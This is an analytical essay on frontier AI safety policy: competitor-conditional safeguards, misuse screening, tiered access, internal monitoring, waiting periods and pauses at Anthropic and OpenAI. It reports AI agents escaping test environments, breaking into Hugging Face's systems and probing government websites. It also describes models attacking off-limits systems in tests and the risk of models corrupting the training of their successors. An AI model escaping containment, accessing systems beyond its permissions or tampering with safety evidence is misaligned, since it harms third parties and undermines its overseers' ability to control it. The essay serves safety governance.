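To see whether a lag of a few months is long enough to matter, suppose people make 100 attempts a year at some kind of attack, spread evenly. Each attempt has a 3% chance of success with a new model's help and no chance without it. Safeguards on the new model would then prevent an expected 0.75 successful attacks if an equally useful open model appears after three months, and 1.5 if it appears after six.

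Those numbers may look small, but the developer will probably release another model before open models catch up, which widens the gap again. A company that relaxed the safeguards on each new model because open models were only a few months behind would always be giving attackers new abilities a few months early. It is more sensible to relax safeguards on older models, or on particular abilities that open models have demonstrably reached, and to keep the newest abilities protected.

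The lag also depends partly on what closed developers do. Anthropic warns that others use thousands of fake accounts to extract its models' capabilities, a practice called distillation, and can then release those capabilities without adequate safeguards. If distillation helps open models catch up, a developer that opens up access to its newest model may shorten the lag it was relying on.

Frontier developers do not seem to have publicly cited open-weight models as a reason for relaxing their misuse safeguards. OpenAI's section 4.3 would allow the argument if another frontier developer published a model with High capability and weak protection. When Anthropic loosened parts of its screening for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cited customers' complaints, more accurate classifiers and the value of defensive work. It didn't argue that the information was available elsewhere.

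### Why biology and cybersecurity differ

Wider access to models that can find software flaws enables some attacks but prevents others, because companies can fix flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them. Anthropic now lets ordinary users of Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Partly because of this change, users of its coding product can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic still sends three kinds of request to its older Opus models: writing exploits (which turn a flaw into a working attack), penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system), and finding flaws in compiled programs.

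Biologists gain a lot from access too. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, nearly half the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. But this kind of medical progress doesn't remove the danger the way fixing a software flaw does, because a better cancer drug doesn't protect people from an engineered virus. Research on vaccines and detection would help, but those defences take time to develop and distribute.

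This also changes how much a delay of a few months helps. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a six-month delay to find and repair flaws, provided they install the repairs. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave its strongest models to selected defenders of important software before the public had anything comparable. In biology, the same delay mostly postpones the danger. That still helps if governments use the time to prepare, and fewer months of exposure mean fewer attempts.

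OpenAI's framework reflects a similar difference in how far society can recover. OpenAI describes its Critical threshold in biology as a threat that could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards." Its description of Critical cyber capability includes attacks on military and industrial systems. Most cyber misuse causes damage that victims can repair, but an attack that shuts down a hospital or power grid could kill people.

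### Fixing only the most severe category

Given these differences, a drafter could put only safeguards against the most severe misuse in the fixed core and let the developer relax the rest if a rival's conduct makes them redundant.

The main argument for keeping core safeguards fixed is that even a nearly redundant safeguard can prevent substantial expected harm if the harm is severe enough. Suppose a biological safeguard would normally prevent a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, and a cyber safeguard would normally prevent a yearly one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 100. If open models have removed 95% of the value of both, relaxing the biological safeguard would still add 50 expected deaths a year, while relaxing the cyber safeguard would add 0.5. An error in the 95% estimate would also matter far more for the biological safeguard. If the true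 figure were 90%, the expected deaths would rise to 100 a year for the biological safeguard and 1 for the cyber safeguard.

Screening for a narrow class of weapons questions now adds about 1% to computing costs and affects few ordinary users, so a developer would gain little by dropping it. Broad restrictions on biology and cybersecurity affect far more legitimate work.

Anthropic's voluntary policy already has roughly this shape. It fixes protections against chemical and biological weapons but has no corresponding row for cyber misuse, so Anthropic is free under that policy to loosen its cyber safeguards for any reason. That is too much freedom if some cyber misuse could be catastrophic. Defining the severe category by harm rather than by subject would be better. The core would then include safeguards against helping unvetted users build working attacks on critical infrastructure, but not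 restrictions on routine vulnerability scanning.

One objection is that a company under pressure will move the boundary. If the fixed core covers only "the most severe" misuse, the company can escape it most easily by deciding that something is slightly less severe. Some evidence supports this worry. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about.

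These changes may all have been reasonable. Anthropic had never made cyber operations a formal category, and thresholds should improve as people learn more. The policy also promises to tighten some safeguards, by extending ASL-3 protections to more uses once models can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. But outsiders cannot always tell an honest correction from a concession to commercial pressure. The cyber change in Fable 5.1, for example, helps defenders, and Anthropic openly presented it as part of its response to customers' feedback. Yet finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it, so someone could describe the change as a sensible refinement or as the start of a gradual weakening of safeguards.

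GovAI argues that Anthropic's old escape clause would have given the company an incentive to claim that the added risk was small even when it wasn't. A boundary between severe and lesser misuse creates the same incentive earlier, when a developer decides which category a misuse risk belongs in.

A wider core would reduce the problem, since a developer would have to move the boundary further before it gained anything. But it would also fix safeguards that hold back defenders and researchers for little benefit, and a company may be more likely to abandon a core it finds unreasonable. The narrow core seems better, as long as the drafter describes the forbidden help concretely and doesn't leave the developer to decide later what counts as severe. Shared measurements could also help. According to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, the company, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed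 an industry-wide scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would make it harder for one company to redefine a serious failure as minor, though it wouldn't determine which subjects the core should cover.

### Tiered access

To win back customers who find its safeguards too strict, a developer can also loosen them for people it has vetted and keep them for everyone else.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current version of this arrangement. Fable and Mythos are again one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities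 on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

The exemptions are limited. When Anthropic introduced the life sciences programme, it said that members would get safeguards suited to professional research and that all its other safeguards would stay in place, so a pharmaceutical company would not get help with hacking. Under the original ASL-3 system, Anthropic checked that an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's usage policy. It kept monitoring exempted users and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

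OpenAI has a similar programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, and its framework lists "trust-based access" as one type of safeguard. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the blogger Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and then applied for Anthropic's, found the two similar.

Tiered access reduces what a developer could gain from a competitor-conditional clause. Suppose strict safeguards would drive away 100 business customers, and 80 of them could pass a check. Exempting those 80 through tiered access would keep their business without helping anonymous attackers. Dropping the safeguards for everyone would keep only 20 more customers and would open the model's most dangerous abilities to the public. The fair comparison is therefore between relaxing a safeguard and improving its exemptions.

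Those remaining 20 customers are a real loss, and they are unlikely to be a random selection. Students, independent researchers and small foreign companies will find it hardest to prove they are trustworthy. By June 2026, Project Glasswing had about 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That is tiny compared with the number of people who do security work. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic has since expanded both verification programmes, but its announcement of Fable 5.1 did not include the number of customers regained through them.

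Commercial pressure can also weaken the vetting of people who apply for exemptions from the safeguards. A developer that kept every classifier in its fixed core could still approve applicants more and more freely as a rival gained on it, until almost anyone who applied could use the unrestricted model. To remain effective, the core must also fix the standard for exemptions, including what applicants must prove and how closely the developer monitors those it approves.

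## Deciding on controls over AI used inside the company

A developer's own staff use a new model before any customer does, so the misuse safeguards on the public product don't cover the model's first weeks of work. In a November essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient.

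Work like this can give a model access to the company's code, data and computers. Anthropic worries that a model in this position could manipulate how the company trains and deploys later models, as well as the evidence it uses to judge their safety. A fault could then spread from one model to the next while the test results still looked reassuring. Employees could also misuse internal tools, which can have fewer restrictions than the public product.

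In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the unreleased model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. The company therefore already had safeguards that would probably have worked, but it wasn't using them on a model that only its own staff could run.

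### The kinds of control

- **Restricted access** limits what a model can reach and who may use it. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation for research work that runs code written by models.
- **Logging** keeps a record of what people and models do. Anthropic's goal is to log every critical activity in AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.
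- **Monitoring** looks for trouble while a model is working. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
- **Waiting periods** keep a new model away from AI research for a set time after training.

### Applying the redundancy test

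These controls mostly guard against harm from the developer's own model, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make that model safer. In the earlier examples, a careless rival reduced a safeguard's value by only about 2% when each model was a separate source of danger, compared with two-thirds for misuse screening.

Internal controls also protect the other safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic expects that AI might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and recommends treating the evidence with suspicion if it does. If a model had corrupted that research without anyone noticing, the developer could no longer trust its estimate of how well its misuse screening works, or its finding that a rival had made some other safeguard redundant. It would be strange to relax internal controls based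 on an analysis that depends on them.

The first of two partial exceptions is misuse by employees. An employee who wants help with a weapon could use a rival's unguarded model instead, so the substitution argument applies, but only if the rival's model is about as capable as the developer's newest internal one.

Waiting periods have two benefits. They give the developer time to examine a new model before it influences its successors, which is useful whatever rivals do. They also slow the overall pace of AI progress, but this benefit shrinks if a rival carries on at full speed. A rival's conduct can therefore make part of a long wait unnecessary, but it barely affects the value of monitoring.

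### What the controls cost

These controls have little redundancy, so the case for a fixed core is stronger here than in the other two families. But they slow research directly, and frontier developers compete on research speed. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that restricts how its staff use AI gives up some of that gain.

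According to OpenAI's figures from August, its new monitoring uses about 20% extra compute. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use that involves tools.

The 20% is a share of the computing being monitored, not of everything OpenAI runs, so Constantin overstates the amount by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If a company has 100 units of computing and spends 30 of them on work that needs monitoring, the monitoring takes 6 units. That is 6% of the total, or about three weeks' worth of computing a year. Losing that much is a real disadvantage in a close race, but it is much smaller than a lead of several months.

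The percentage may also fall, as it did for Anthropic's misuse classifiers. It is probably harder to reduce for internal monitoring, because the monitor has to follow long sequences of actions, but a developer that treated 20% as permanent might be too pessimistic.

Delays, including the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, may have hurt OpenAI more than the computing bill. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

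Much of this came from introducing controls in a hurry. If a company has already rebuilt its research systems, relaxing the controls later saves only the resources needed to run them, because the engineering time has already been spent.

The August improvements did not prevent another pause. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer, and within hours it said it had halted training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that agents had also escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend, and that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

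*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's November call for shared standards, in which they wrote that this pause in training and testing came "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and OpenAI has an interest in describing its caution as a sacrifice. But a company plausibly loses ground when it stops training without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

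### When low redundancy meets high cost

A developer in a close race has a strong commercial reason to drop its controls over AI used inside the company, despite a strong safety reason to keep them. The case for letting it drop them is Anthropic's argument that the world may end up less safe if careful companies fall behind careless ones.

The argument for relaxing safeguards to stay ahead of less careful rivals assumes that the careful company's models will be safer. It is weaker for internal controls than for other safeguards, because monitoring and restricted access are a large part of what makes those models safer. A developer that gives up these controls may stay ahead with a model it understands no better than its rivals understand theirs.

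Anthropic also argues that a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research, but a developer can design controls that mostly restrict capabilities research and protect much of its safety research. When OpenAI moved its work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. Anthropic's waiting period restricts only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

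In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. In another test, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. If these encouraging results continued, a developer could reasonably need less monitoring, but the reason would be its own model's behaviour, whether or not a rival had cut its safeguards. Astra was still flagged for some serious misaligned behaviour in the simulation, and a developer that had stopped monitoring would not see such behaviour.

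### The 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. In the same essay, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of the competitive pressure on Anthropic.

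A short wait costs a company less than it might appear to, because its researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 25% faster. Researchers who have to wait for it work at 80% of the new pace, so they lose a fifth of each day:

| Length of wait | Research time lost per model | Lost per year, with three new models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 8.4 days |
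| 60 days | 12 days | 36 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 54 days |

On these invented figures, a company could promise a 14-day wait whatever its rivals did and lose little time. A 90-day wait could use up a two-month lead within about a year. The losses would grow if new models sped up research more. If each model doubled the pace, the company would lose 7 days per model even with a 14-day wait, but slowing down would also matter more.

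Häggström, a critic of the AI race, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the policy would delay Anthropic's loss of control by 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before then and no progress during each wait. He calls these assumptions optimistic, and the table suggests they are. If research continues at 80% of the new pace during the waits, six of them delay progress by only about 17 days.

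He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Someone who accepts his estimate of the danger would want Anthropic to stop altogether, not just wait longer. Even people who think a careful company should stay in the race can accept from his criticism that the 14 days can't be justified as a serious way to slow AI progress. The wait is useful mainly because it gives Anthropic time to examine the model.

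So the developer could divide the safeguard into a fixed wait, long enough to test a new model properly, and a further wait that depends on rivals accepting one too. Anthropic's position already looks much like this, with a wait of 14 days on its own and 60 or more if the law binds everyone. But the company hasn't explained why 14 days is enough for testing, and a drafter should base the fixed wait on how long the tests take.

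### Lasting commitments and single decisions

Most of what the two companies announced in 2026 was a response to a particular situation, which is weaker than a commitment about future situations.

| Measure | What the company did | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | Required it for the training and evaluations described above | Continuing internal requirement, but not part of the April 2025 framework |
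| OpenAI's two-week pause | Stopped some reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards | Single decision, now over |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stopped training until it was confident that it had additional safeguards | Single decision, though OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Applied it to every model that advances the frontier | Recurring rule, adopted "as an experiment" |
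| Anthropic's delay of internal deployment | Postponed the full internal use of one frontier model | Single decision |

The monitoring requirement and the 14-day wait come closest to being fixed safeguards, because both apply to future models and neither has an exception based on what competitors do. Either company could still withdraw its measure without breaking its safety framework. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, which leaves the company free to end or lengthen it, and Amodei has said the number of days may grow.

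As worded, the waiting rule also lets Anthropic judge which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and which research is aimed at improving capabilities. If Anthropic would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway, the rule may change little in practice.

The pauses are poor candidates for a fixed core in their present form. A developer can't sensibly promise a two-week pause, since nobody knows how long the next repair will take. It can, however, promise to stop the affected work after a serious failure and not restart it until it has met a stated standard. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, so outsiders have no standard to compare the result against.

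### The difficulty of checking

Customers and researchers can test a public model's screening themselves, but they can't see whether a company monitors the models its staff use, so a promise to keep internal controls is the hardest of these promises to check. Amodei has conceded the general problem. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he says in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

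Outsiders may also learn late that a control has been weakened. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers the company's position on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic relaxed its monitoring just after that date, the change might not appear in a report for about seven months. When an internal model turns out to pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed, however, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days. Outsiders might therefore hear about a riskier new model well before they heard about weaker controls on an old one.

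Incidents reveal some failures, but mainly those that reach other people's computers. Hugging Face could notice an attack on its own systems, but people outside OpenAI probably wouldn't notice if a model had tampered with the training of its successor.

Some people are better placed to check. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could recognise a false description of their own work, and it has a process for reporting noncompliance anonymously. Outside evaluators with access to the company can check directly. Law enforcement officials may also have some power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that Attorneys General secured commitments from OpenAI covering decisions such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model and when to resume training after an incident.

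These checks are incomplete, so a bare promise doesn't deserve much trust, but the objection is a poor reason to make the controls conditional instead. If a clause let a developer relax its internal monitoring when a rival did, the developer would need to know what happens inside the rival, which is even harder to find out than what the developer itself does. A relative floor would have the same problem, whereas an evaluator checking an absolute floor needs access to only one company.

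## Choosing what may be relaxed and estimating what it wins back

Suppose a drafter puts SL3 weight security, screening for the most severe misuse and most internal controls in the fixed core. What remains to relax mostly concerns how long the developer waits, how sure it has to be and who checks its work:

| What the developer may relax | What it regains | What protection is lost |
|---|---|---|
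| Length of testing before release | Days or weeks per model | Time to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Refusals in borderline areas | Customers with legitimate work | Some obstacles to the early steps of misuse |
| Staged or restricted release | Earlier sales to the general public | A trial with few users, and a head start for defenders |
| Strength of the argument required before proceeding | Possibly many months | The rule that serious doubt is a reason to wait |
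| Promises to pause development | Weeks to years of training time | Time to repair safeguards, and a public signal of danger |
| Targets in a safety roadmap | Staff and computing for other work | Future improvements |
| Timing of outside review | Weeks, if release would otherwise wait for it | The chance for outsiders to object before release |

Refusals of borderline requests are the easiest to relax, because the developer can restore them within days and most of the people they block are doing nothing wrong.

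Testing time is harder to judge, because a strict timetable can make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality efforts to draw out its models' capabilities. A drafter can avoid this problem by fixing which tests the developer must complete and leaving the number of days flexible.

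Some roadmap targets are safer to postpone than others, so they should not all be treated alike. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of its targets by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Postponing either target would have done little immediate harm, whereas postponing its goal of logging all critical AI development would leave a gap in its internal controls.

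Outside review can take longer than the gap between models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February, and takes into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR separately reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April, about two months after publication. The updated review applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. A developer that releases a model before it is reviewed might save two months, but may have moved on to a stronger model by the time the review is finished.

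Accepting a weaker standard of argument could save the most time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, describes the difficulty of establishing how risky a model is in a personal post (Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it felt it could no longer argue convincingly that its models posed little risk. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer that had to settle such a question before going ahead could wait a very long time.

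### Putting delay and computing on one scale

A drafter can't easily compare six weeks of delay with a 20% computing overhead until both are in the same units. One possible unit is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The cost of a delay is then:

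*Points lost = 14 × weeks of delay ÷ 52*

For a delay of six weeks, like the one Anthropic announced in November, this gives 1.6 points.

Another measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The six-week delay, or about 1.4 months, therefore lowers the time horizon of a company's model by a factor of 2^(1.4 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.3. A company that would have had a model capable of 26-hour tasks has one capable of 20-hour tasks instead.

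With a 20% overhead, work that used to take 100 units of computing takes 120, so each unit does about 83% as much. The resulting loss in points depends on what we assume about how progress scales with computing. If progress is proportional to computing, the company advances 17% more slowly and loses 2.3 points over a year. If progress grows only with the square root of computing, it loses about 1.2 points. Both figures assume that the overhead applies to everything the company runs. If only 30% of its computing needs monitoring, as in the earlier example, the 2.3-point loss falls to 0.8.

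Lost customers can be measured on the same scale if the company would have spent their money on computing. A 2% fall in revenue that cut the company's computing by 2% would set it back by up to 0.3 points a year.

These are some rough results, with progress proportional to computing:

| Safeguard | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers with a 1% overhead on all computing | 0.1 a year |
| Two extra weeks of testing before each release | 0.5 |
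| Monitoring with a 20% overhead on 30% of computing | 0.8 a year |
| A six-week delay before training | 1.6 |
| A two-month wait for outside review before each release | 2.3 |
| A nine-month wait for better evidence of risk | 10.5 |

The two release delays do not accumulate across models, as long as researchers keep working on the next model in the meantime. The company's products are always two weeks or two months behind where they could be, but the gap does not grow. Delays to training do accumulate, because each model starts later than it would have, so three two-week delays in a year put the company six weeks behind.

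The conversion is least reliable for a single company over a short period. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any developer, while each developer's own progress comes in jumps when it finishes a model. A six-week delay might make no difference to customers, or it might mean missing the month when a large client chooses a supplier. Staff can also do other useful work during a delay, so 1.6 points is too high. But if AI's own contribution has doubled the pace of progress, the same delay amounts to 3.2 points. Most of the tasks in METR's measure involve software, so it may be a poor guide to progress in other fields.

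Even so, the differences in the table are large enough to be useful. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A three-month lead equals 3.5 points on this scale. Dropping the classifiers would recover almost none of those points, while abandoning a demanding standard of argument could recover several times as many. A company under pressure would therefore want to make the standard conditional but would not mind promising to keep the classifiers.

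### When a relaxable item supports a fixed one

A developer can keep a safeguard in place while cutting the work that makes it effective. Suppose attackers discover four new jailbreaks a year for a model with fixed misuse classifiers. If the developer tests constantly and repairs each weakness within a week, the model is exposed for about four weeks a year. If it cuts testing to save time and takes ten weeks to notice each weakness, the model is exposed for about 40 weeks. The classifiers run all year in both cases, so the developer can truthfully say that it has kept its fixed safeguard.

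Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections covers this kind of testing, but it only requires the classifiers to be at least as robust as the first generation. Anthropic separately recommends that the whole industry make a strong case that attackers can't reliably get round the classifiers, a standard it expects to meet but doesn't guarantee. If attackers improve, Anthropic could keep its promise with classifiers that were good enough in 2025 but no longer are.

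Reporting can support a safeguard too. Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic's staff considered changing the classifiers or granting exemptions, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report. A drafter who treated that report as paperwork and let the developer postpone it would remove pressure that had been protecting the classifiers.

To check whether a relaxable item supports a fixed one, a drafter can ask:

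1. If the fixed safeguard stopped working, would the developer find out later, or never, without this item?
2. Does the developer need this item to know whether the fixed safeguard applies to a particular model?
3. Does the fixed safeguard have to meet a standard that only this item measures?
4. If the fixed safeguard failed, is this item what would force the developer to repair it?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the part of the item that meets that condition belongs in the core. Jailbreak tests meet the first and third conditions. Tests for dangerous capabilities meet the second, since a company that doesn't know what its model can do may never apply the safeguards meant for it. METR, which helped develop the original concept of these policies, proposed a similar rule in 2023. Its proposal included an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were rushing ahead, but the passage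 that Karnofsky quotes still required that developer to test rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

A promise to pause can meet the fourth condition. GovAI notes that Anthropic has removed its earlier language about pausing, which makes it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't meet its unilateral commitments. Making SL3 security a fixed requirement achieves very little if the developer may keep training without it. The core should therefore include a promise to stop until the core safeguards work again. This is easy to confuse with a promise to stop until all catastrophic risk is acceptably low, which goes much further and which Anthropic made conditional.

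### The dispute over conditional pauses

Pausing was central to these policies from the start. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up AI until protective measures improve. In February 2026, Anthropic kept its concrete ASL-3 protections regardless of competitors, but made its wider duty to delay and the accompanying "strong argument" standard depend on competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and adds to it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

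Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training, as Futurism reported. Karnofsky thought the old policy implied protection against state-backed attackers once models reached its next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders considered it reasonably likely that models would reach them within two years. He saw no way to achieve that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. With the frontier advancing 14 points a year, no company could do either and stay near it.

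Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced the company to stop, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. This matters to any drafter, because a very burdensome safeguard can bias the tests that decide when it applies.

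Critics reply that Anthropic made the most important part conditional. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many people understood the "core safety motivation" for such policies to be the if-then structure, especially the idea that Anthropic would pause if danger passed some threshold. The concrete protections deal with dangers that somebody has already described, while the promise to pause covered dangers for which nobody yet knew the right safeguard, which may be the worst ones. Karnofsky's own post lends this some support, since he counts the jailbreak protections as a partial success but says that novices making chemical and biological weapons are not in the highest-stakes category.

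How much was lost depends partly on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause. Karnofsky goes further and writes that no frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, under a framework that calls for a halt at its Critical threshold, is slight evidence against this, though two weeks may not count as significant. But even a promise that a company might break can have some value. GovAI points out that Anthropic's old promise raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, and that a Risk Report admitting to high risk won't provoke the same reaction.

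Anthropic's views also changed during the year. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was arguing that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and in November Amodei announced the six-week delay. He still considers stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable, but even this partial change shows that Anthropic had options between an open-ended pause and no promise at all. It could have committed to a limited delay, such as six weeks, whenever its security or alignment work had fallen behind, with each delay losing it about 1.6 points.

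The company could also have made other kinds of limited promises. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or investment for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Board approval would take little time, and a staffing minimum would stop the company from quietly moving safety researchers to other work when a rival pulled ahead.

The critics are right that the open-ended promise covered the most serious cases, and Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic couldn't have kept it for years on its own. A drafter's best response is to make the open-ended promise conditional and add a shorter one that stays fixed. Anthropic made its promise conditional but didn't add a fixed one.

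### Whether relaxing makes a company more competitive

Competitor-conditional clauses are based on the assumption that relaxing safeguards helps a developer compete. That is clearly true of some safeguards, but customers and job candidates may value others.

The evidence on recruits is mixed. Amodei says that candidates choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, but as its chief executive he has a reason to believe this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), suggests that candidates may praise a safety practice because they have to show cultural fit to get a job at Anthropic, which gives rival companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters. On LessWrong, the commenter who defended the promise to pause said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but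 that he had seen few specifics about who had relied on what.

Karnofsky also expects that a company that paused alone would help its rivals recruit and raise money. That is compatible with Amodei's experience, because an engineer may prefer the more careful of two frontier companies and still not want to join one that has stopped building.

Whether relaxing a safeguard wins back customers depends partly on whether they notice it. Amodei says only that customers, like recruits, "sometimes" reward responsible practices. The evidence that they dislike refusals is better. Karnofsky says the routine work of running the classifiers includes handling complaints about wrongly blocked requests and deciding who deserves an exemption, and Anthropic loosened its cyber screening in September partly because of such complaints. Most customers never see how long a company tested a model or when outsiders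 reviewed it. They notice only if the product arrives late or is worse than a rival's. Relaxing borderline refusals can therefore win customers back directly, while shorter testing helps only if the time saved matters in the market.

Relaxing safeguards can also lose customers, as Anthropic found when a jailbreak led to export controls on Fable 5. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It is still among the leading companies, which suggests that a developer can absorb some of these losses, though nobody knows how far ahead it would be otherwise.

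Before relaxing anything, a developer should compare what it would regain with how far behind it is. If it is level with its rival, the half point gained by cutting two weeks of testing might decide which company wins a contract. If it is three months behind, the same cut only narrows the gap from 3.5 points to 3 and leaves it with a less thoroughly tested model.

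## Working out what a fixed core does to deterrence

A developer that relaxes a safeguard may win back time or customers at a rival's expense. A rival that expected this might hesitate to cut its own safeguards first, and the clause would then do some good without anyone using it. Putting safeguards in a fixed core removes part of that threat.

The companies don't present their clauses as threats. OpenAI's stated reason for section 4.3 is that another developer's carelessness could limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk. In an earlier report, quoted by a commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gave a related reason for "escape clauses", which is that responsible companies may end up at a disadvantage if irresponsible ones ignore such commitments. Both arguments are about avoiding a pointless sacrifice. Anthropic comes closer to discussing incentives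 when it writes that its competitor commitments may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom, but those commitments are mostly upward clauses.

Treating a downward clause as a deterrent is therefore an outsider's interpretation. It is still worth working through, because rivals can calculate how the clause would affect them, whatever the drafter intended.

### When a rival would mind

The clause deters a rival only if the developer's response would take business or a lead from that rival. If a rival cuts a month of testing to reach the market first and the developer does the same, the rival loses the whole advantage it hoped for. If the developer instead weakened its weight security, the rival would lose much less, and it might even benefit if thieves became more interested in the developer's model than in the rival's.

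Relaxing safeguards in response also adds danger, which the rival shares. But a company that has just cut its safeguards to get ahead probably doesn't give that danger much weight. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacles to slowing a race into discounting (companies value early profits more than later ones), the hazard that each company imposes on others, and the contest between them. A threat to relax safeguards mainly affects the contest, by shrinking the prize for cutting safeguards first.

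### A simple model

A rival that cares only about its own position will cut its safeguards if

*gain from cutting > p × L*

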